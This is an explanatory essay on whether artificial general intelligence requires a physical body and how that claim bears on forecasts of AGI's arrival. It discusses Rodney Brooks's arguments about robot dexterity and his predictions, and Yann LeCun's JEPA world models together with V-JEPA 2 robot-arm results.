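# From the claim that AGI needs a body to estimates of when AGI arrives

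## What must be added before "AGI needs a body" gives a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's, rather than one that only plays chess or only translates. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learned at first from text alone, and researchers disagree about whether such systems can become AGI. One old objection is that intelligence depends on a body, because people and animals learn by moving about, handling things and seeing what happens. This objection easily leads to the forecast that AGI must be far off, because robots are still clumsy.

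"AGI needs a body" is a claim about what AGI depends on, and it doesn't include a date. To get a date, one also has to estimate how long suitable bodies will take to develop, give some reason to think that nothing else can substitute for them, and judge what other work remains in the meantime.

### Embodiment and grounding

Embodiment means having a physical body that senses and acts on the world, which a warehouse robot has and a chatbot lacks. Grounding is the link between a system's symbols or internal states and the things they are about. A person who looks up a word in a dictionary written in a language they don't know finds only more unknown words, and a system that has learned from text alone may be in the same position. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, asks whether a model's tokens, the fragments of text it processes, connect to anything beyond other tokens.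 The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990.

Embodiment and grounding are often discussed together because a body is one obvious source of grounding, but they are distinct. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, list embodiment and grounding as separate problems, alongside causality and memory, that language models must overcome to reach human-level intelligence. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept that intelligence needs grounding but deny that it needs a body.

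The necessity claim therefore has a strong and a weak version. The strong necessity thesis holds that general intelligence can arise only in a system that itself learns through a physical body, in which case AGI would have to wait for adequate robots. The weak necessity thesis holds that general intelligence needs experience of a responsive or richly sensed world, but that simulation or recordings made by other bodies can supply it. If only the weak thesis is true, AGI might not need robots, and the bottleneck may be the quality of a simulator or the amount of video.

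### What counts as AGI

The date also depends on the definition of AGI. On a cognitive definition, AGI is AI that matches people at mental work, and physical skill is not tested. For example, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. The paper adapts the tests that psychologists use on people to produce a score from 0 to 100%. Ten abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning, working memory and speed, count for 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Those models are old now, but their worst failing was in an ability with no obvious connection to having a body. Advocates of embodiment would reply that living in the world is exactly what allows continual learning from experience.

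Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills and touch to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators. The psychological theory behind their test is broader. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the psychologist Kevin McGrew's list of 16 broad human abilities includes smell, touch, the sense of movement and psychomotor skill, and the AGI definition drops the six physical or sensory entries. The definition still includes knowledge about the physical world, and one sample common-sense question concerns a glass bottle dropped on concrete. A person can accept this cognitive definition and still hold the strong necessity thesis, because the thesis is about what a system must go through before it can pass the test, not whether the test includes manual skill.

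A physical-work definition requires AGI to do manual work as well, and so requires robots whatever thinking turns out to need. The best-known example is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a public forecasting site. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, contains the criteria in full. A single unified software system must be able to:

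- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can exchange text, images and audio with the participants and ask hard questions meant to unmask the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or something equivalent, on its own, from human-readable instructions and with suitable actuators;
- reach at least 75% accuracy on every task, and 90% on average, in a question-and-answer dataset that covers many fields of expertise;
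- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only its first answer to each.

"Unified" means, for instance, that the system can report its progress in words while it builds the car. A bundle of specialist programs would fail. The wording has changed slightly over time. In the March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the third criterion no longer has a 75% minimum, but the model car is unchanged.

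The system must meet all four criteria, so the date depends on whichever is met last. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, calls the definition too strict for this reason. Robotics lags, so an AI able to do remote office jobs could arrive before one that can assemble the model car. The review also calls the definition too lenient because it doesn't test for long projects or original scientific insight. In March 2026, forecasters on the site gave a median date of September 2032 for a system with this particular mix of abilities.

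The model car test is a low bar for a definition that includes physical work, because one successful demonstration is enough and nobody has to manufacture robots in quantity. The bar is much higher in Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers, which 80,000 Hours also describes. There, "high-level machine intelligence" exists when AI can accomplish every task better or more cheaply than humans, so the cost of robots matters as well as their skill.

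### What academic statements of necessity claim

Researchers who argue that AGI needs embodiment differ on what it is needed for. In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue that AGI cannot emerge without embodiment, although they grant that many individual abilities can. They point out that a planner looking for a feasible route has to understand things like overhead clearance and how much weight a floor can bear. Their second, separate claim is that language is only an interpretation of reality. The sentence "pork belly can be eaten" leaves out cooking, cleanliness, allergies and religious rules, and any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately rests on other people having eaten similar bananas. The banana argument doesn't show that AGI itself needs a body, because it traces the knowledge to somebody's body, which need not be the learner's.

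Tan and Jaiswal also make a second claim, about how AGI will be recognized. No accepted test for AGI exists, so in practice its arrival will be a matter of consensus. They believe most discerning researchers won't accept that AGI has arrived until an AI has successfully controlled a robot in live, uncontrolled settings over an extended period. They may well be right about researchers, but this would date the consensus, which could come years after AGI itself.

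Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue in *Position* that embodiment supplies true understanding, including a grasp of which truths matter for deciding how to act. They call embodied AI the necessary next step towards general AI, with language models as one component. Part of their evidence is an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. One kitten could move about and control a carousel while another could only watch. Both received the same visual input, but only the active kitten's vision developed normally. Since both kittens had bodies in the physical world and differed in control, the result counts in favor of interaction and somewhat against passive recordings, but it doesn't show whether the world that responds has to be physical. It is also unclear how far findings about the development of a kitten's eyesight apply to machine learning.

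Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues are more guarded in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which came out of a workshop in August 2025. They hypothesize that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for generally intelligent agents, mainly because the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and human behavior is continuous with that of chimpanzees, dolphins and octopuses. Bakshi also works from the human case, but treats it as a sample of one and insists on a test that separates what any general intelligence would require from what humans happen to have. The existence of embodied intelligence alone does not show which is which. Fellous and colleagues also concede that language models may already be showing "simulated" general intelligence, and that embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind. This concession matters for dates because, on a definition that scores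 performance, such as Hendrycks and colleagues', a simulation that passed all ten parts would be AGI.

Although their titles don't suggest it, all three papers use "embodiment" to cover more than physical bodies. Tan and Jaiswal's working definition allows a virtual environment, and Fellous and colleagues include simulated systems. Paolo and colleagues go furthest. They count an intelligent router as embodied if it senses the traffic on a telecommunications network and adapts to it, and they expect that language models acting as personal assistants could become embodied agents in a world of symbols. By these definitions, the papers support the weak thesis. Tan and Jaiswal's paper also partly supports the strong one, since they want the convincing demonstration to happen in the real world, which they consider harder and less repeatable than any simulation.

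Tan and Jaiswal don't say when AGI will arrive, and neither do Paolo and colleagues. Paolo and colleagues list the obstacles, but not how long each will take to overcome. These are the lack of a theory of learning for agents whose own actions shape their data, noisy sensors, simulators that differ from reality, poor generalization to new settings, and chips too hot, heavy and power-hungry to carry around. Fellous and colleagues give 5-, 10- and 20-year outlooks, but for neuromorphic engineering, the design of hardware modeled on nervous systems. Their five-year list includes a digital twin built from a complete map of a mouse's brain connections, and their list for 20 years and beyond includes human-level touch and smell. A reader could infer from the last item that AGI will arrive in the mid-2040s or later, but would have to supply the premise that AGI needs human-level touch. The scaling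 hypothesis holds that larger models, more data and more computing power will lead to general intelligence. Bakshi expects AGI to take longer than this hypothesis implies, but doesn't say how much longer.

### The five premises

An argument from the body to a late date needs all of the following:

1. General intelligence requires a body, or experience of a world.
2. Present systems lack it.
3. Supplying it will take at least D years.
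4. Nothing can substitute for it.
5. The work cannot proceed in parallel with the rest of what AGI needs, or it will finish last.

Tan and Jaiswal, Paolo and colleagues, and Fellous and colleagues mostly argue for the first two premises. The second can become false over time. In 2024 Paolo and colleagues criticized language models as static because they had learned from fixed collections of data. An AI agent that works on a computer network, sees the results and keeps learning from them would meet their definition of embodiment, so it would make premise 2 false by that definition without any progress in robotics.

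Robots, data, factories and money enter the argument at premise 3. D depends heavily on what the body is for. Small children learn a great deal despite poor coordination, so a robot body good enough for learning might exist long before one good enough for plumbing. Using an estimate of when robots will do skilled manual work as the date when they could support learning will therefore tend to make D too large.

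Premise 4 follows almost directly from the strong thesis, which already excludes simulated and second-hand experience. Under the weak thesis, premise 4 fails as a claim about robots. Anyone who holds the weak thesis and still expects a long wait has to argue that simulation and recordings will take D years to become good enough. Paolo and colleagues make simulators central to their own program, partly because developers can run many of them at once and faster than a real robot could learn.

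Premises 1 to 4 together establish only that AGI will not arrive sooner than D years from now. If the other obstacles take longer than D years to clear, this lower bound does not affect the date. Premise 5 is therefore needed to show that the need for a body delays AGI.

### From premises to years

Let T_rest be the year in which everything else that AGI needs is ready, and T_body the year in which capable bodies, or an adequate substitute for them, become available. If the two lines of work go on side by side, the later one decides:

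AGI arrives at max(T_rest, T_body)

The implied delay is the time by which the body requirement moves AGI later than it would otherwise arrive:

implied delay = max(0, T_body − T_rest)

The zero is there because bodies that come early do not bring AGI forward; they wait for the rest. In the other arrangement the work runs in series. The decisive learning cannot start until capable bodies exist, and it then takes L years:

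AGI arrives at T_body + L

This formula assumes that everything else is ready by the time the learning ends. If it is not, AGI arrives at T_rest.

To illustrate the formulas with invented years, suppose that T_rest is 2031. If the work runs in parallel and capable bodies arrive in 2034, AGI also arrives in 2034, an implied delay of three years. If bodies arrive in 2029, AGI arrives in 2031 and there is no delay. If the work runs in series and learning takes five years, bodies in 2034 give AGI in 2039, a delay of eight years, and bodies in 2029 give AGI in 2034, a delay of three. With these numbers, two people who agree completely about robots can differ by five years on when AGI arrives because one thinks the work runs in parallel and the other thinks it runs in series.

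The formula depends on both the thesis and the definition:

| | Cognitive definition | Physical-work definition |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong necessity thesis** | T_body + L, where T_body is the year of bodies good enough to learn with | T_body + L, or the year robots can do the required work, if that is later |
| **Weak necessity thesis** | max(T_rest, T_body), where T_body is the year simulation or recordings suffice | max(T_rest, T_body), where T_body is the year robots can do the required work |
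| **No necessity thesis** | T_rest, with no delay | max(T_rest, T_body), where T_body is the year robots can do the required work |

L is perhaps the least discussed of these quantities. Someone who takes human childhood as the model might put it at more than a decade, as suggested by Tan and Jaiswal's remark that young teenagers among early humans would have been old enough to hunt and gather for themselves. But a child learns from only one body, and Fellous and colleagues, in their five-year outlook, expect fleets of devices to learn faster than single ones. The formulas also treat T_rest and T_body as independent, but if AI without a body can speed up robotics, an earlier T_rest would make T_body earlier too.

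The strong thesis does not guarantee a late date even in the series case. Someone who thinks the robots of 2026 are already good enough to learn with can set T_body at 2026, add five years of learning, and arrive at 2031, when the rest is ready anyway. Someone who believes thinking does not require a body, but counts a machine as AGI only if it can also do a plumber's work, may arrive at a date well after 2031.

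## The view that intelligence needs a physical body and robots are far off

The best-known defender of this view is the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and now builds wheeled warehouse robots at Robust.AI. Since 2018 he has put dates on his predictions and scored them publicly every January, so readers can check his expectations for robots separately from those for AGI.

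### Intelligence from the bottom up

In his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks argued from how long each step of evolution took. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and vertebrates and insects about three billion years later. Humans in roughly their present form appeared about 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Brooks inferred that moving and sensing well enough to survive is the hard part, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can do that. He called mobility, sharp vision and survival skills "a necessary basis for the development of true intelligence".

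He built his robots accordingly, in layers that each connected sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept a robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The robot had no central model of its surroundings, so it checked its sensors again whenever it needed information.

The order in which abilities evolved is weak evidence that machines must acquire them in the same order. Language could evolve only in animals that already had bodies, so the fossil record would look the same whether or not a body is necessary. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), Oren Etzioni argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, because an agent can also act in an operating system or a database, which are real environments where experiments are much cheaper. Language models have since acquired language without first being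 able to get around as an insect can.

### Does Brooks still think a body is necessary?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks concedes that language models have succeeded as "self-contained language machines, with none of the long expected grounding", and admits that their success made his head spin. He still considers the lack of grounding a problem. In an interview for Newsweek's *The Myth Buster*, he warned against taking the models' fluency as a sign of broader abilities.

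His other writing also doesn't claim that intelligence strictly requires a body. In his 2011 essay *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, Brooks praises Turing for seeing in 1948 that a robot that learns from the world was probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine. That doesn't make it the only way, and Turing himself advised starting with a brain "more or less without a body" and giving it games, languages and mathematics. When Brooks explained in 2020 why he expects human-level AI so late, he didn't mention bodies.

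His recent claims are therefore mostly about difficulty and robots. Others still make the broader case that intelligence needs a body. In Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), whose title echoes a 1990 paper by Brooks, roboticists argue that a chatbot's fluency doesn't settle whether it is intelligent.

Brooks defines embodiment more strictly than the academic papers that call it necessary. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he repeats his 1991 distinction between situated and embodied machines. A situated machine responds to the here and now of the world, while an embodied one has a body and its actions immediately affect what it senses. The telecommunications router that Paolo and colleagues count as embodied would only be situated by this definition. Brooks thinks current training methods make robots only situated too, because they ignore forces and inertia,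 which turns robots into "just apps with legs and arms".

### The argument from touch

The dexterity essay is aimed at companies such as Figure and Tesla, which want humanoid robots to take over existing manual jobs without any change to the workplace. Such robots would need hands about as good as a person's. In 2025 both companies turned to video of people at work as training data. Much of it is egocentric, meaning it is recorded from the wearer's viewpoint. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras. Brooks objects that cameras miss most of what makes hands skillful.

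The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle indentation, which lets a person feel shape and texture. Others detect the faint vibration of an object beginning to slip. Deeper receptors respond to stretched skin and stronger vibrations, while sensors in the muscles and tendons register length and tension. Biologists have so far found fifteen families of neurons involved in touch.

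Brooks illustrates the point with two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a person takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, the same person has anesthetized fingertips, fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, despite having normal sight and feeling in the rest of the hand. This is good evidence that people rely on their fingertips. But the person did light the match, and the films don't show how much practice with numb fingers would help, or how a machine that never had touch would learn. When a reader suggested that robots could learn from other kinds of sensor, Brooks replied that he did not object to that. He rejects learning from ordinary cameras alone.

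Teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely to record training examples, loses much of the same information. According to Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, the operator usually gets no sense of force at the wrist, can do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them, feels nothing through its skin, and works with a precision of about 1 to 3 centimeters. An operator can fold a towel under these limits but probably can't light a match. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has partly remedied this with a robot hand fixed alongside a glove. The wearer's fingers drive the robot's fingers, and touch sensors on the robot record the contact. The wearer feels only forces at the joints, as Brooks acknowledged in a correction to the essay.

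Supporters of the video approach point to speech recognition, image labeling and language models, where learning from huge datasets beat hand-designed rules. Brooks answers that engineers had already worked out how to present the data in each case:

- Speech systems usually get sound that software has cut into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split into frequency bands. These methods go back to telephone engineers, who had to find out how much of a signal a listener needs.
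- The image networks that took over in 2012 had a convolutional structure, which recognizes a cat in the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Kunihiko Fukushima had modeled this structure on cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.
- Language models get text in tokens, and writing was already a technology for carrying language across distance and time.

Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

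This history is evidence that well-prepared data helped, but not that learning fails without it. Later systems also needed less preparation. The speech model wav2vec 2.0 (2020) learned from the raw sound wave, and vision transformers, also from 2020, dropped most of the convolutional structure. One of Brooks's readers pointed out that skeptics used to say models could never master language either, because words refer to things outside the text. The reader still agreed with Brooks about robots, because there is no collection of dexterity data comparable to the text on the internet. The roboticist Ken Goldberg has tried to measure this shortage.

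Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most learn a policy, a rule that turns the current sensor readings into the next action. He suspects that people instead follow a plan for the whole task and use touch to adjust it. In January 2026 he said he was confident for at least ten years that companies are collecting the wrong data and learning the wrong thing. He was less sure of his argument that learning may be the wrong approach altogether, which he said "may not hold up".

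### Why large walking robots are dangerous

Human legs store energy in springy tendons, but today's humanoids are stiff and keep their balance by pumping in energy through powerful motors. If the robot falls anyway, that energy goes into its fast-moving metal legs. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has 2³ = 8 times the mass, so its limbs carry eight times the energy at the same speed. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 meters from a full-sized walking robot. The red stop button that factories require on other robots doesn't remove the danger, because a balancing robot may fall over when it loses power.

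A commenter speaking for the makers of Digit, a warehouse humanoid, replied that factories already fence robots off from workers and can do the same with humanoids. The commenter also called a 24-month plan for a robot that can safely leave its enclosure "a conservative timeline", but Brooks said he doubted it would happen that soon.

Even if Brooks is right, the danger matters more for elder care than for AGI, because a robot can learn inside an enclosure or on wheels. It would matter for AGI if a machine had to grow up among people, as a child does. Brooks has some sympathy with that idea. He wrote in a 2011 essay that his work builds on Turing's suggestion that people learn largely from the culture around them.

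### The predictions and how they have fared

All the dates below come from Brooks's list of January 1, 2018, except those for human-level AI.

| Prediction | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Robots |
| Deployed robots carry packages from the vehicle to inside the front door | Not before 2028 | Robots |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Not before 2030; by 2040 "(I hope!)" | Robots |
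| A robot on sale can get around almost any US home | Not before 2030 (expensive) or 2035 (affordable) | Robots |
| An AI system has an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | General intelligence, far below human level |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | General intelligence in a robot, below human level |
| A robot has any real idea of its own existence, or understands that humans exist as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Human-like understanding in a robot |
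| Human-level AI | 2200, later 2300 | AGI |

Only the last row is a forecast of AGI. For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Martin Ford asked leading AI researchers for the year by which AGI would be at least 50% likely. Eighteen gave one, and Brooks's 2200 was the latest. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks wished he had said 2300. His estimate has changed little since. Fernholz's December 2025 New York Times profile, *He’s the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, reports that Brooks plans a book on why people won't create intelligence artificially for another 300 years.

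The 2019 post also contains Brooks's most direct argument from robots to AGI. He argues that an AGI should be able to drive a car at least as well as a person, so AGI can't arrive before cars that can drive themselves anywhere. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years", and Brooks took this to put AGI after about 2050. The argument holds if the definition of AGI includes driving, but a cognitive definition leaves it out. The date is less well supported, because a reader quoted another interview in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and a phase-in over 30 to 50. That would make the longer figure the time it takes driverless cars to spread, rather than the time until the first one works. Brooks rejected this reading and said that Urmson meant full autonomy.

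In January 2026 Brooks judged that his 2018 predictions had held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He had also predicted that the next big thing after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that somebody had already published the key idea. Language models fit that description, although he says he had no idea they would be the next big thing. In late July 2026 he retired the old tables in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and scored the elder-care and delivery predictions as correct, 18 months early. He wrote that nobody had solidly demonstrated even one of the elder-care tasks.

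Brooks has a strong record of predicting how slowly robots reach homes and streets, and it deserves weight against company executives' promises of humanoids in a few years. It is much weaker evidence about AGI. Most of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date, so slow progress of any kind makes them come true, and he scores them himself. For example, he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Many Waymo passengers would say they already use one, but Brooks still lists the prediction as open, and he doesn't count Waymo's cars as truly driverless because staff can help them remotely.

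In March 2025, Brooks announced on social media a newer set of five forecasts for the decade to January 1, 2036, which he then repeated in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. He predicts that "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036," though he accepts that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic by this standard. He also expects walking humanoids to stay unsafe at close quarters unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical system. Another forecast doesn't mention AGI but is more relevant to it. Brooks expects several candidates to replace today's artificial neurons, whose basic design dates from 1960, but no clear winner by 2036. On that forecast, if AGI needs such a replacement, it won't arrive before then either. None of the five forecasts covers anything after 2036.

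### The argument from slow deployment

Brooks also expects robots to be late because so much work remains after an idea succeeds in the laboratory. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he separates four processes that he thinks people confuse:

- A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
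- Hype can go from nothing to everywhere in about a year, as it did with AI agents.
- Mass adoption of a well-engineered product typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
- A technology reshapes the world economy only after more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use.

Brooks's main example of slow hardware is self-driving cars. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987. In 2026 Waymo, the US leader, was licensed for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. When a reader asked whether such cycles are getting shorter, Brooks called this the mistake of thinking that this time is different. He dismisses the idea too quickly, at least for software, since chatbots came into everyday use within a few years of their release.

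Price is another obstacle for robots. Chips became exponentially cheaper because engineers kept shrinking their parts, but a robot that lifts real loads can't shrink in the same way. Brooks, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), guesses that today's machines may be four times as large as they need to be, which might eventually allow a fourfold cut in price. But he is optimistic about some robots. In his slides for a September 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, he announces a "golden age" for deployments, because phones, electric scooters and smart appliances have made cameras, motors, batteries and processors cheap.

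Mass adoption and economic change come after the invention, so they don't delay AGI under most definitions. One system in a laboratory could pass Hendrycks and colleagues' test, and one robot could assemble the Metaculus model car. Slow deployment matters if the definition includes cost, as in Katja Grace's survey, or if the AI has to learn from data recorded by many robots at work. The 10 to 20 years for research do apply to AGI, but nobody knows when they began. Language models took about sixty years of research by Brooks's account, but about five if counted from the 2017 paper that introduced their core design.

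### Which premises make the date late

To get from Brooks's view of robots to a late date for AGI, one needs most of the following:

1. AGI must have manual skill, or must learn through a body that has it. Brooks argued for something like this in 1991. His recent work mostly assumes it.
2. The body must be about as dexterous as a human one. He argues this for humanoids that are meant to replace workers, but not for a machine that only has to learn.
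3. Dexterity of that kind requires a rich sense of touch. He argues this in detail.
4. Engineers will need decades to provide it. He argues this from the past pace of robotics and assumes that the pace will continue.
5. Human-level thinking needs a technology that nobody has invented yet, and it is centuries away. He supports the need for a new technology with an analogy and gives no derivation for the centuries.

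People who define AGI by cognitive ability and think a machine can learn enough from text and software will reject the premise that AGI needs a body. They can accept everything Brooks says about hands and still expect AGI soon.

Surgery is a good counterexample to the claim that robots need human-like hands and rich touch. Surgeons have for many years cut and sewn tissue through the da Vinci robot, which has slim instruments, often with simple jaws. Earlier models gave them almost no sense of touch, so they worked mainly by sight. Simple grippers and a camera image can therefore be enough for very delicate work, and much of what robots lack is control. A machine might still be unable to learn the skill from video, since the surgeons had learned to use their own hands with touch. The towel-folding robots that Holson describes use only pinch grips, and Brooks himself reports that suction grippers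 now pick objects from jumbled piles much better than any jointed hand and might learn from purely visual data. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Digit's maker, Agility Robotics, told Fernholz that general-purpose robots can be valuable without human-level dexterity. A robot that only has to support learning may need even less dexterity.

On the estimate that robots are decades away, other researchers told Fernholz that they can add touch sensors to their robots or use the data that a robot's sensors record during teleoperation. It is unclear whether this would be cheap enough for a business, but a research laboratory could afford a few expensive robot hands.

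Most of the wait in Brooks's forecast of 2300 comes from the need for a technology that hasn't been invented. If the strong necessity thesis is true, dexterous hands arrive in 2060, twenty years later than Brooks hoped, and the machine then needs a childhood of 15 years, AGI would arrive in 2075, more than two centuries before his date. Brooks gives his reason for the longer wait in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the 2020 post that leaves bodies out. He compares current AI to airplanes and human-level intelligence to the Moon. Better airplanes will never get there, because the trip requires rockets, which work on different principles. He says he held the belief first and then found an analogy to fit it. He also says that nobody can yet estimate how hard the new technology will be to invent. If so, the forecast should be a wide range of dates that includes some early ones as well as 2300.

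## The view that learning from the physical world needs a new kind of model

Yann LeCun agrees with Brooks that human-level AI needs something today's chatbots lack, but he thinks he knows roughly what is missing and expects human-level AI within years or decades, not centuries. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on neural networks. In late 2025 he left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris.

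He holds a version of the weak necessity thesis. He thinks a machine has to learn from rich sensory data, but it can get most of that data just by watching video, so the number of robots matters little. The slow step is designing a model that can learn from such data.

In *World Models* (2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun asks why AI can write code and pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table. A ten-year-old can do that, and load the dishwasher, without practicing first. He answers that language models handle sequences of symbols well but continuous, noisy signals badly. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he said in July 2026 that they are "completely useless, essentially" on signals such as video and industrial sensor readings.

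### The four-year-old and the chatbot

LeCun often supports this view by comparing the data that reaches a young child's eyes with the text used to train a large language model:

- **Text:** 3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes each = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes.
- **Child:** 16,000 waking hours in four years × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibers × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

So the child has received slightly more data than the model, although a person reading nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to read the text. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes LeCun's conclusion that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text".

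The totals are so close that doubling the text would reverse the result. A bigger problem is that bytes don't measure useful information. By this count, a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives as much data as one who spends it in a playground. If 99% of what the eyes send could be predicted from the moment before (an invented figure), the remainder would be about 1% of the size of the text. Text is already condensed, because people wrote down what they thought was worth recording.

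According to *Yann LeCun's Argument* (2026), a summary of his views, LeCun answers the point about redundancy by saying that it is essential for self-supervised learning. In this method, a model learns by predicting one part of its data from another, so if the parts had nothing in common, there would be nothing to learn. Redundancy therefore explains why a machine can learn from video at all, but it doesn't make the number of bytes a good measure of how much the machine can learn.

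Blind children also develop general intelligence, which is another difficulty for LeCun's argument. He says they get their data through touch, but the two hands together have only about 34,000 receptors for light pressure, which at one byte per second each would supply less than 2% of his figure for the eyes. Hearing and the rest of the skin add more, though probably not enough to make up the difference, so the volume of sensory data can't be what matters most.

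Video isn't scarce either. LeCun points out that people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube in about 30 minutes. V-JEPA 2, a model he helped develop at Meta, learned from more than a million hours, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it doesn't understand the world as a four-year-old does. The hours aren't strictly comparable, since the model mostly saw short clips at low resolution, but a shortage of video is clearly not the main obstacle. LeCun thinks the main obstacle is the learning method. Someone impressed by Held and Hein's kitten experiment could say instead that children learn by acting, which no amount of watching replaces. We can't tell from the byte comparison which of them is right.

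### Predicting an encoding instead of pixels

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. JEPA is a way to build a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, including in response to actions.

A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to fill in every detail, even the position of each leaf on a tree in the wind, which nobody can predict. Early video predictors, including some that LeCun worked on, produced a blurred average of the possible futures. Newer generators avoid the blur by sampling one possible future, but they still use computing power on details that don't matter for most decisions. A JEPA predicts a summary of the scene, which can omit details like the positions of the leaves.

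Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained their model in this way:

1. An encoder, a neural network, turns each small patch of a video clip into a list of numbers, called its encoding.
2. The training program hides some of the patches. A second network, the predictor, estimates the encodings of the hidden patches from the visible ones.
3. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the correct answers. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the error.

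In symbols, training minimizes

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where x is the clip with patches hidden, y is the full clip, E is the encoder, Ē is its slow copy, P is the predictor and Δ marks which patches are missing. The double bars add up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual numbers.

If the encoder gave every scene the same encoding, the predictor would meet this objective perfectly, but the model would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Producing the answers with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which isn't trained directly on the error, helps prevent it. SIGReg, a newer method LeCun developed with Randall Balestriero, instead pushes the encodings to spread out in a bell curve in every direction.

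At this stage the model can fill in gaps in a video but has no information about what a robot's actions do. The team therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on recordings of a robot arm. It predicts the next encoding from the current encoding, the position of the gripper and a proposed movement.

The robot then plans by search. A person supplies a photograph of the goal, and the encoder converts it to an encoding. The planner tries hundreds of random movements in the model, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, samples new movements similar to them, and repeats this several times. The robot makes the best movement, looks again and plans the next one. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that JEPA planning works because the model both predicts the effects of actions and makes those predictions in encodings rather than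 pixels.

The encoder and predictor in V-JEPA 2 are both transformers, the same type of network that language models use, so the term "new architecture" can be misleading. LeCun wants to change what the network learns to predict and how the system chooses its actions.

He also wants to add a hierarchy, which V-JEPA 2 lacks. Each level would predict less detail over a longer period than the one below. In his example of a trip from his office in New York to Paris, a high level would plan to get to the airport, a lower one would plan to go down to the street and find a taxi, and the lowest would control the muscles.

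### V-JEPA 2 on real robot arms

For the robot experiment, Assran and colleagues used less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public dataset that people recorded by teleoperating a Franka arm. The clips had no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded. The team then ran the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in Droid, with one ordinary camera and no further training.

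They compared it with Octo, a robot model that imitates demonstrations. Octo had learned from more than a million recorded robot movements before the team trained it further on Droid. Each success rate below is the average of ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
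| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

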